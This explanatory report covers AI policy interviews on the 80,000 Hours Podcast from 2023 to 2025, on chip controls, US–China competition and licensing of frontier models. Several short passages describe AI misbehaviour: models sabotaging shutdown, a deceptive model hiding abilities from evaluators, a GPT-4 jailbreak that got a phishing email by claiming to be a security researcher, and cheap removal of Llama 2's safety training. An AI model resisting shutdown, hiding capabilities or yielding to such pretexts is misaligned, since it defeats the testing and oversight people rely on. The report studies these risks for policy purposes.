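# AI governance and policy interviews on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, 2023 to 2025

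## The podcast, its policy guests and the ideas they share

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is an interview show about large global problems and careers that help address them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that gives career advice and is named for the rough number of hours in a working life. The first episode came out in June 2017. Between June 2023 and December 2025, while governments were drafting some of their first rules for advanced artificial intelligence, the show ran a series of long interviews on AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls that could determine who builds powerful AI systems and on what terms. Six guests stand out for their proposals. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang focused on the chips that AI needs. Markus Anderljung and Mustafa Suleyman wanted binding rules for the companies that build the largest models. Vitalik Buterin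 and Allan Dafoe discussed the more basic problem of how far anyone can steer a technology once rivals are competing to build it.

### What 80,000 Hours believes, and who pays for it

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* breaks the case into five claims. First, companies will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because such systems would be worth a lot of money. Second, developers cannot reliably choose those goals, and almost any goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Third, a capable enough system could take control away from humanity. Fourth, companies might build one anyway, without adequate safeguards. Fifth, few people work on the problem, and more work would help. The case depends heavily on the second claim, for which the article cites experiments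 in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but it calls the evidence so far "far from definitive". The fourth claim is most relevant to governance because it concerns companies' incentives.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* lists both loss of control and the risk that dictators or others might use AI to concentrate power. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend and containing them if they don't.

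In April 2025, 80,000 Hours went further, announcing in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that nearly all its new work would concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It reasoned that AGI might arrive within a decade and that laws and norms could still be influenced, but acknowledged that it was "taking a bet". Until January 2026, the post referred to AGI by 2030. A footnote now gives 2030 to 2035 a higher probability than the years before 2030, with neither period above 50%. All six main interviews predate the announcement, when the podcast still covered many subjects, though 80,000 Hours had long since decided which mattered most.

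80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, according to its *Our donors* page. More than £20 million of this came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. 80,000 Hours says it has taken no corporate donations in exchange for promotion. Its ideas grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

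### The interviews

Rob Wiblin, who trained in economics and genetics and joined 80,000 Hours in 2015, hosts most of the episodes discussed here. Luisa Rodriguez, the second host, previously did research on global priorities and helped the philosopher Will MacAskill with his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Both are open about having views on AI. When Wiblin spoke to Buterin in 2024, he put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at around 10 percent, and called this almost the most inconvenient figure to hold. He thought the benefits of speed would easily outweigh a risk of one in 10,000 and that the current path would be madness at one in two, but that at around 10 percent it was hard to say whether the benefits justified the risk.

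| Guest | Episode | Date | Host | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennart Heim | #155 | 22 June 2023 | Rob Wiblin | Track large stocks of AI chips and tie access to safety rules |
| Markus Anderljung | #156 | 10 July 2023 | Luisa Rodriguez | Regulate the most capable models, with licences as one tool |
| Mustafa Suleyman | #162 | 1 September 2023 | Rob Wiblin | Impose binding rules on AI companies and restrict open release of future models |
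| Sihao Huang | #193 | 18 July 2024 | Luisa Rodriguez | Keep a US lead through chip controls while negotiating with China |
| Vitalik Buterin | #194 | 26 July 2024 | Rob Wiblin | Speed up technologies that favour defence |
| Allan Dafoe | #212 | 14 February 2025 | Rob Wiblin | Find where competition leaves room for choice, and push there |

Most conversations last between one and three hours, and 80,000 Hours publishes full transcripts. Longer interviews leave more time to test a proposal. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) runs for more than three hours, though roughly the last twenty minutes are a separate article on information security. About twenty minutes of the interview itself fall under the heading "Rob not buying that any of this will work". Suleyman had a book to promote and a new company to run, and Wiblin told listeners that "we only got an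 hour with him". Wiblin used the hour for questions on which Suleyman's ten years at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, might give him unusual knowledge.

Three other guests made arguments that bear on the six. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, appeared in episode #157 on 24 July 2023 (Podchaser, *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI*, 2023). He thought demanding better and safer AI would work better in politics than calling for a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, appeared in November 2025. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, appeared in episode #230 on 10 December 2025.

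### The political setting in early 2023

The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT the next month and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Between those releases, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which went by the name Sydney, began telling people that they were its enemies. Buterin later told 80,000 Hours that this was when many people saw that the technology could be frightening. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Within two weeks, hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that summer that the previous six months had gone better for policy than he expected, mainly because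 ChatGPT had persuaded the public that these systems mattered. Rodriguez asked whether the field still lacked proposals that a government could readily adopt. Anderljung said this was much less of a problem than before. Officials and companies had started to act, so the work had shifted from asking what might help to asking what a good version of a particular rule would look like. But he said the same excitement had also drawn money into the industry and set Google and Microsoft against each other, which could speed up development before regulators were ready.

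### Compute, scaling and other basic terms

The AI models that the guests discuss each consist of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Training* is the process of finding good weights. A language model starts with random weights and predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. *Running* the model, which engineers call inference, means using the trained weights to answer a question. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months. A single answer takes very little computation, but the total for millions of users is large.

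*Compute* means both the specialised chips and data centres that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. The amount is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (Chip speeds use the same abbreviation for operations per second, and the podcast transcripts sometimes mix the two.) Anderljung and his co-authors suggested 10²⁶ FLOP of training as one marker of a model that needs special rules. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the top speed of the Nvidia H100 that companies were buying in 2023, would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach that total. Ten thousand of these chips running at full speed would take just under four months. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so reaching the total would require more chips or more time.

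The case for regulating compute is based on a physical difference between chips and the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone with access to data and algorithms can copy them from a hard drive, but only a few firms can make advanced chips, and two projects cannot use the same chip at the same moment.

*Scaling laws* explain why a regulator can learn something about a model from the amount of compute used to train it. A model's loss is its error on its training task. As developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together, loss falls along a smooth curve, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting it by roughly the same proportion. Dafoe, in conversation with 80,000 Hours, called these regularities his generation's Moore's law, after the steady growth over decades in the number of transistors on a chip. They let companies plan years ahead. Anderljung thought they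 also made governance more tractable, because if the strongest systems need the most resources, only a handful of organisations can build them and a government knows where to look.

The curve predicts loss, which nobody regulates. Anderljung gave the example of multiplying three-digit numbers, which language models of the time did very badly until, at some scale, they fairly suddenly improved. A regulator who knows how much compute went into a model can therefore guess its general strength reasonably well, but not its particular skills. The other weakness of relying on compute is that algorithms improve, so a given level of skill needs less compute each year. Wiblin worried that training that once took a supercomputer might eventually be possible on a home computer.

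A *frontier model* is a broadly capable model at or near the most advanced level at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not count as one now. A developer releases a model with *open weights* when it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, study it and retrain it, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. Meta's Llama 2 was the prominent example when Suleyman spoke. He considered that release harmless but objected to doing the same with every later generation.

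The *offence–defence balance* compares how hard it is to attack with a technology and how hard it is to defend against that attack. If one person with a cheap model could design a dangerous virus, while protection required vaccinating everybody, the balance would favour offence. If the same model found software flaws and the software's owners could fix them before attackers used them, the balance might favour defence. The question becomes urgent once powerful models spread beyond the few organisations that can afford to train them. Heim and Wiblin both thought that governments and large companies might then have to rely on their own, better models to stop attacks, perhaps too fast for people to take part in the decisions. They found that prospect "more terrifying than reassuring", according to Wiblin and Harris's summary.

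### How the guests were connected

Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. He left for DeepMind in 2021, after informally advising two of its three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Suleyman was the third. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that working inside the company gave him a better view of the decisions its leaders faced and more chances to influence them. By 2023 Heim was studying compute at GovAI and Anderljung was its head of policy. Dafoe named Anderljung among the people who had come through GovAI, along with Jade Leung, who went on to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Safety Institute.

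Leung was also one of the 26 people who wrote the paper on regulating frontier models that Anderljung came on the show to discuss. Others worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so employees of companies that the rules would bind had helped to write the proposal. They knew things about training large models that few outsiders did, but they also had an interest in the result. Suleyman acknowledged a similar conflict. He had raised a fortune to build large models and was arguing against giving such models away, which he called "a total conflict of interest" while insisting that he was right.

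Huang and Buterin were less closely connected to this circle. Huang was a fellow at RAND, the American policy research organisation, and had spent the previous academic year in Beijing, but he too referred listeners to Heim's episode when he explained how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement. Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, feared that an institution strong enough to keep AI safe could become a world government from which nobody could escape, a concern that gets less attention in the GovAI interviews.

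Despite these different backgrounds, all six thought that AI could change the world on a scale that few inventions have, and all took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Several also saw competition as a source of the danger. Anderljung expected it to push developers into releasing systems they did not understand, Huang compared the two governments to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off, and Dafoe had built an academic theory around military and economic rivalry. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Heim and Anderljung, for example, both settled on compute as the thing to regulate, but they were colleagues at the same small institute, so their opinions are far from independent.

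People who would have rejected the premise or been burdened by the rules are mostly missing from these six conversations. Developers of open models appear only in Suleyman's account of their anger, and Chinese officials only in Huang's account of their policies. Much of the criticism of the proposals came from Wiblin, who shared his guests' alarm but often doubted their remedies. The series did not interview Ball, a self-described sceptic of regulation, at length until the end of 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that rules written too early could lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent.

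## Controlling AI chips and competing with China: Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang

Heim begins his case for compute governance by noting that a government can withhold chips, while anyone can copy algorithms and data. Chips are also easier to count. A gigabyte of Wikipedia is worth more to a developer than a gigabyte of Reddit, and nobody agrees on how to measure that difference in quality. But an inspector who knows how many chips a company has can work out the most computation it could have done in a year. In Wiblin and Harris's published transcript, Heim called these properties "fundamental features" of compute. He treated the concentration of the chip industry as a separate advantage because it could change.

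Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them. TSMC is a Taiwanese manufacturer with, by Heim's estimate, about 90% of the market for cutting-edge chips. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those. American firms supply lasers and software that the other companies depend on, so the US government can put pressure on the whole supply chain. A regulator could also restrict AI chips without affecting almost anyone who uses other chips. Heim estimated that AI chips in data centres make up less than 1% of all chips, and the processor in a phone is far too slow for training a large model.

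### Counting chips and checking their use

Heim said governments can use compute for knowledge, distribution and enforcement. They can find out who has chips and what they are doing with them. They can steer chips towards people they want to help, as the US and UK were starting to do for university researchers, and away from careless developers. They can also cut off a company that breaks the rules. Heim had come to see compute as useful only alongside other policies. A compute threshold determines when a rule applies, but somebody still has to decide what the rule requires, for example, whether developers need the licences that Anderljung proposed.

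Heim's most concrete idea was a registry of everyone who holds more than 5,000 AI chips. He estimated that training a model large enough to worry about might take that many chips about six months. If they were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, slightly more than outside estimates for GPT-4. In 2023, probably fewer than 30 organisations were ordering even 1,000 chips for months at a time. Most AI companies rented from cloud providers or were cloud providers themselves, so a regulator could ask a few cloud providers to check on their customers.

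Heim explained to Wiblin and Harris that cloud providers bill by the number of chips and hours, so they can estimate the largest model a customer could have trained. They can't see the work itself, so they can't tell whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or spent months answering users' questions. Customers rely on this privacy. Netflix, for example, rents computers from Amazon, which runs a competing video service. Heim hoped cryptographers would find a way for developers to prove how they had used their chips without revealing their secrets. He thought developers could feasibly prove that a training run took place, but proving that their remaining chips had not trained anything was an open research problem. An agreement to limit training would need both proofs.

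Another option is to build the rules into the chips, so that a chip refuses unapproved training or records its work. Heim was wary of this. Nvidia had once made some gaming chips slow down when they mined a cryptocurrency, and people got round the limit even though Nvidia knew exactly which calculation to look for. AI training varies much more, and governments would have far more money and motivation than cryptocurrency miners. If a country relied on such a mechanism and a rival broke it, the rival would have full use of the chips. Heim preferred to keep chips in well-guarded data centres and let people use them over the internet, so that the owners could end access at any time. Wiblin worried that so much monitoring could help an authoritarian government. Heim shared the worry, but they left it for a future episode.

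### The export controls and their revisions

The US controls of October 2022 aimed both to stop China from making advanced chips and to stop it from buying them. Heim was more confident about the first aim. He found the second "more debatable" but supported it on balance, though he would have preferred a treaty.

His main criticism concerned the rule's limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. The rule covered chips that combined high computing performance with a fast interconnect, and it set the limit at 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips that constantly share results, so officials hoped the rule would restrict AI supercomputers but not gaming computers. Nvidia kept the computing performance the same, cut the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second and went on selling to China. Heim told Wiblin and Harris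 that the slower interconnect would impose a penalty of perhaps 10%, or 30% at most, on a Chinese developer. He wanted a penalty of tenfold or more, because anyone who thought AI important would accept the smaller one.

Later events supported him. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. The slower links didn't stop DeepSeek from training the model, though its engineers did a lot of work to reduce traffic between the chips.

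By then the US had changed the rule. In October 2023 it replaced the interconnect test with limits on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density (total processing performance divided by chip area). These limits covered the H800, so Nvidia responded with the H20, which is much slower than the H100 at calculation but has more memory bandwidth. Huang told 80,000 Hours that this made it very good for running models, as opposed to training them. The US began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, agreed that summer to grant them, and in December 2025 announced that it would allow sales of the stronger H200.

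None of these limits prevented Chinese companies from renting chips that stayed abroad. Heim had argued in 2023 that rented compute was easier to govern than exported chips, because the owner can switch it off. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*.

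### When could anyone train GPT-4?

Wiblin doubted that controls on chips could work for long. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Wiblin asked when an individual could train an equivalent model for $100,000. The cost would have to fall a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings. Heim said that better algorithms were halving the compute needed each year, and that the price of compute was halving every two years. Together, these trends halve the cost 1.5 times a year.

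log₂(1,000) ÷ 1.5 = 9.97 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.6 years

Heim said seven to eight years. He also said that hardware might take 2.5 years to double in value for money, which would lengthen the calculated time to 7.1 years. Either way, the date falls around 2030. The starting price is uncertain too, since Heim guessed that the final training run might have accounted for less than half of the $100 million. Starting from $50 million would make the date eight months earlier.

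He thought the real date would be later. The figure for algorithms came from image recognition and might not hold for language models. Leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. Memory was improving more slowly than calculation speed, and the largest models were already far too big to fit in a single chip's memory. Wiblin replied that such obstacles cause only short delays when costs fall exponentially. At Heim's rates, a problem that makes training four times as expensive delays the date by only 16 months.

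One comparison suggests that costs have fallen much faster than this. Heim's rates imply that matching GPT-4 would cost about $11 million by August 2025. That month OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that roughly matches GPT-4's original score on a broad exam called MMLU and is far better at mathematics. Its training run cost a little over $400,000, based on the chip-hours in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and any contribution from OpenAI's larger models. A more direct comparison comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who trained a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73 in early 2026. He put the cost of the 2019 original at about $43,000. That is a fall of about 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.8 that Heim's rates imply. At 2.5 times a year, a thousandfold fall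 takes seven and a half years.

The registry, which would list holders of more than 5,000 chips, could have missed both the small OpenAI model, which needed a little over 210,000 chip-hours (roughly 300 chips for a month), and DeepSeek, which used 2,048 chips. Training at home is still impractical, because $100,000 buys perhaps three or four H100s, which would take six to eight years to train the small OpenAI model. Small developers still have to rent chips, so cloud companies could still check on them, though they would have to check many more customers.

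Heim didn't dispute that cheaper training would spread dangerous abilities. In reply, he applied to compute the argument of *Societal and governance implications of data efficiency*, a paper by Aaron Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe. Greater efficiency has an *access effect*, because more people can afford a model of a given ability, and a *performance effect*, because the leaders get a better model for the money they already spend. By the time amateurs can train a GPT-4, he argued, the leaders will have something much stronger to defend everyone else with. Small differences in performance might matter a great deal. For example, a self-driving car that works 98% of the time is useless, and the first one that works all the time could take the whole market.

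How far ahead the leaders stay depends on how much they spend. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the compute used to train leading models was doubling every six months. At that rate it would grow 10,000-fold in 6.6 years, while hardware would become only ten times cheaper. The leader's bill would therefore rise from $100 million to $100 billion in the time it takes the amateur's to fall to $100,000. Heim acknowledged that this growth might not continue forever, and that attackers have such a large advantage in some kinds of attack that a better model may not help the defender enough. Buterin's work on defensive technology starts from that problem.

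### Huang on Chinese AI and its chips

A year after Heim's interview, Huang described the controls' effects to 80,000 Hours in more detail. In Beijing in mid-2023, he heard that laboratories were combining old and new Nvidia chips with Huawei chips and even gaming cards, in systems that crashed every few days. By July 2024 the laboratories had recovered, mostly by using Nvidia chips they had stockpiled or that the rules still allowed. Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek had models approaching GPT-4's level. Huang estimated that China was 1.5 to two years behind in language models but at the forefront of some kinds of computer vision, including surveillance. He thought China was "not closing in on the US and UK very fast".

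A single figure for a whole country's AI capabilities leaves out a lot of detail. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, described an earlier index by the researcher Jeff Ding, which put Chinese AI capabilities at about half of America's. Ding had used the number of mobile phone users as a proxy for access to data, and he came to think it was better to compare the countries one field at a time. Huang's estimate has the advantage of comparing similar products.

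Huang expected a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back for several years. Smugglers had brought in perhaps tens of thousands of restricted chips, though he stressed that the number was very uncertain. Chinese factories could make chips with 7-nanometre technology, which the rest of the world had introduced in 2018, but without ASML's best machines they produced ten to a hundred times fewer advanced wafers than factories elsewhere. Money alone had not solved this, even though China's national chip fund had invested more than $100 billion. Wuhan lost at least $2 billion on a chip company that turned out to be a fraud. To catch up, China would have to reproduce the work of specialist firms in half a dozen countries. Huang thought it could probably do so some time after 2030, at great expense.

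Regulation might also have slowed Chinese companies, and in 2023 Heim thought censorship would take "a big hit" on the industry. Huang was more cautious. China's internet regulator had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and generative AI. Users of image generators had to register with a national identity number, and chatbots had to respect socialist values. But after companies objected, the regulator dropped some of the strictest draft requirements, including one to retrain a misbehaving model within 30 days. The rules also covered only products available to the public, so a company could train any model in its own laboratory, where a dangerous one would first appear. Huang still saw an opportunity, because officials who already inspected models for political content could learn to inspect them for other dangers.

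Huang worried most about how the competition might end. In one scenario, set in 2040, the US is about to let AI systems speed up AI research, and a Chinese leader who fears permanent American dominance considers a nuclear strike. Huang suggested three ways to avoid a race: a lead so large that there is no contest, agreements that each side can verify, and a credible promise to share the benefits. The first makes the third harder, because if export controls give the US a commanding lead, Chinese leaders have more reason to fear how it will use that lead and need more reassurance. Huang's main example of reassurance was helping poorer countries use AI, which seems unlikely to satisfy a government worried about its own survival.

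### Dangerous models that need little compute

Heim's approach has a limit however strictly governments enforce it, because some AI systems need relatively little compute. Huang told 80,000 Hours that the largest biological design tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need orders of magnitude less compute than leading language models. A system that only carries out cyberattacks might also need less, because it could learn from narrower data and would not need general reasoning. China already had enough chips for both.

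Training compute is a much weaker guide to the danger of specialised models than of general ones. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would miss the specialised models, and a lower one would cover many harmless projects. Heim's registry could still help find the largest general systems, but it couldn't be the main protection against an engineered virus.

Huang only conjectured that a small specialised model could be good at cyberattacks, and the clearest recent example of a model with hacking skills is a large general one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing it in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Much of the hacking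 skill evidently came with general ability, and compute thresholds are more likely to catch a large general model than a small specialised one. But Moonshot published the weights in November, and once people have downloaded them, controls on training chips no longer matter much.

### Toner's doubts and the position in late 2026

On the podcast in November 2025, Toner agreed with Heim that the case for controlling chipmaking machines was stronger than the case for controlling chips. She led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank whose research had helped to bring about the controls. Keeping the machines from China would leave it dependent on American chips, and no other country could supply them instead. But she said the US had neglected the controls on machines while it argued about chips. Officials had first justified the chip controls by citing China's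 army and its human rights abuses, then advanced AI, and by 2025 the White House's AI adviser defined success as selling more American chips. These aims require different rules, which helps to explain the reversals over the H20. Toner also saw little evidence that China's leaders were racing towards AGI as the American companies were.

Huang put the gap between the US and China at about nine months, possibly more, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the strongest public American models by some months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index. China has therefore narrowed the gap in released models faster than Huang expected. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true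 gap is probably wider.

Chips still constrain the Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas data centres. This fits Huang's view that domestic chips would not be enough. It also suggests that the earlier controls were weaker than they looked, because leading Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips abroad all along.

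Another way around the controls is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heim said in 2023 that this makes it easier to approach an existing model, though probably not to surpass it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (2026) quoted one American official who considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, stricter chip rules will achieve less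 than their supporters hope, because the American company has already done the most expensive part of the work on its own chips.

Diplomacy has moved further than Toner expected. In 2025 she described two governments that were "barely talking at all", and said China had sent specialists in handling Americans who knew little about AI to official talks in Geneva the year before. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. Huang had wanted a similar channel so that each side would know whom to call in a crisis. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026). The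 US Treasury secretary added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included that promise. The technical checks that Heim and Huang thought an agreement would need are still mostly at the research stage.

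## Licensing frontier models and persuading politicians: Markus Anderljung and Mustafa Suleyman

A government could use a chip registry to identify which developers can train very large models, but it would still have to decide what to require of them. Anderljung and Suleyman both proposed requirements in the summer of 2023. Anderljung wanted governments to approve the most capable models before release, much as they approve new drugs. Suleyman also wanted binding rules, and he planned to train models large enough to be covered by them.

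### Three reasons to act before release

Most AI rules at the time applied to particular uses, such as law enforcement. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the most severe risks, because people can use a broadly capable model almost anywhere and even its developer may not know what it can do.

People keep discovering a model's skills long after its release. Anderljung's example was a riddle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Models, like many people, answered that the ball costs ten cents. When users told them to reason step by step, they got the right answer, five cents. Users discovered this technique only after the models were released, and it helped with many other tasks. A test before release therefore measures only what testers know how to get the model to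 do at the time. Some researchers think new skills appear less suddenly than Anderljung suggested, and attribute the apparent jumps to tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Even if they are right, a developer can miss a skill that nobody thought to test.

Developers also can't reliably stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. One of Anderljung's colleagues got GPT-4 to write an email designed to trick a particular politician into clicking a link. He told the model that he was a cybersecurity researcher, which a real researcher would also say.

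The third problem is proliferation. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Stanford researchers then built an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600, though later work found that such imitations fall short of the original.

The case for early rules depends on these problems occurring together. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers if it learns that the model can help design a weapon, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Thieves can also take a model before release, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted some rules to apply during training as well.

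### What a licence would require

The paper proposed that experts write safety standards, that developers report to a regulator so it can see what they are building, and that the government enforce the standards. It described licences as justified only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023. Anderljung was keener on licensing than some of his co-authors. He told 80,000 Hours that he would license companies to be frontier developers, license each release, and probably license each new training run too.

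There are precedents for regulating development as well as sale. In the US, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. Anderljung also mentioned large banks where a regulator's employee has worked on site and sat in on certain meetings since the financial crisis. He suggested limiting how much larger a new model could be than the last one its developer had shown to be safe. To catch unlicensed developers, he would have cloud providers check their largest customers.

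A compute threshold such as the paper's 10²⁶ FLOP is easy to apply. A developer can work out before training whether it will cross the threshold, and anyone who can afford so much compute can probably afford to comply. But better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, as Heim estimated, a model just under the threshold in 2026 would be about as capable as one that took 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. The paper suggested lowering the threshold by formula as models improved on standard tests.

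In his interview that July, Ezra Klein doubted that licensing could pass unless ordinary consumer products were exempt. The threshold partly addresses this concern, because a company that builds a shopping assistant on somebody else's licensed model would not need its own licence. But ChatGPT is a consumer product that runs on a frontier model, and an exemption broad enough to cover it would defeat the purpose of the law.

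Licensed developers would have four duties. They would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, let outside experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. The paper suggested repeating a lighter version of the assessment about every three months. It also gave examples of how the results might determine a release:

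| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely for perhaps a year |
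| Severe risk, with some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also help a pathogen evade them | Release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it |

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't check users' identities, so these rules would effectively ban the open release of the vaccine assistant.

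### The minefield

Anderljung compared AI development to a society crossing a minefield. The leading developers walk in front, and regulation should make them look for mines before stepping on them. When they find one, such as a way of training models that lets them design biological weapons, the government forbids others to train models that way. But as compute gets cheaper, many more people will eventually be able to train such models, so somebody has to disarm the mine before then, for instance by getting companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

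The plan therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the best ones. Anderljung guessed that the gap was about two years and might widen slightly. Suleyman expected it to stay at two to three years until at least 2028. By December 2026 it had shrunk to some months, which leaves far less time to counter any dangers.

Licensing also depends on finding dangerous abilities, and Anderljung admitted that tests can't prove a model lacks one. Testers can only try hard to make the model show the ability. Each failed attempt makes it less likely that the ability exists, but a different prompt might still reveal it. A deceptive model would also have reason to hide its abilities. Testers can set traps, such as a fake button that appears to let the model copy itself, though Anderljung worried that models would get harder to fool as they improved. A licence would show that skilled people had looked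 for a danger and failed to find it, which is weaker evidence than an aircraft certificate provides.

Much would depend on who tested the models. OpenAI had about 50 outside testers working on GPT-4 for six months, and Anderljung expected the same effort to be "woefully inadequate" for later models. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that academic testers might later take what they learned to a competitor. He preferred the security consultants that companies already pay to break into their computers, because the consultants' business depends on keeping secrets.

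### Suleyman's demands and his own company

Suleyman tried for years to involve outsiders in decisions at DeepMind and Google, without success. Google appointed an ethics board of nine independent members, who could not block anything. Critics objected that one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had made offensive remarks about gay and transgender people. Members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. According to Suleyman, Google's parent company then became too nervous to carry out a plan to make DeepMind a separate company with a legal duty to consider the public. Anderljung argued for legal requirements because competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suleyman's experience suggests another reason, since a company can abolish an oversight board whenever the board becomes a nuisance.

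In July 2023 Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded, was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He wanted some of these to become law. Audits would establish the size of each company's latest model, and a framework of forbidden capabilities would stop models from coaching people to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He also wanted to keep AI out of elections, so that a chatbot could not even compare two candidates. The audits and the framework fit easily into Anderljung's scheme. The election rule would also block accurate information, and Suleyman accepted that people could evade it with open models.

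Suleyman's warning about open release concerned models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of 2023, which he thought could give small groups state-like power. He was less worried about the models of the time, partly because he thought removing a model's safety training was "pretty hard". In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Suleyman had more confidence in removing dangerous material from the training data, but when Moonshot later tried this with material on cyberattacks, its model's hacking score fell only modestly.

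Many listeners asked how Suleyman could call for slowing down while Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. He said it would have 22,000 H100 chips by December 2023. At 40% of full speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, so his own training run could have needed one of Anderljung's licences. (That is about seven times the estimates for GPT-4. Suleyman spoke of training a model 100 times larger than the leading ones within 18 months, which would have taken these chips about seven years.)

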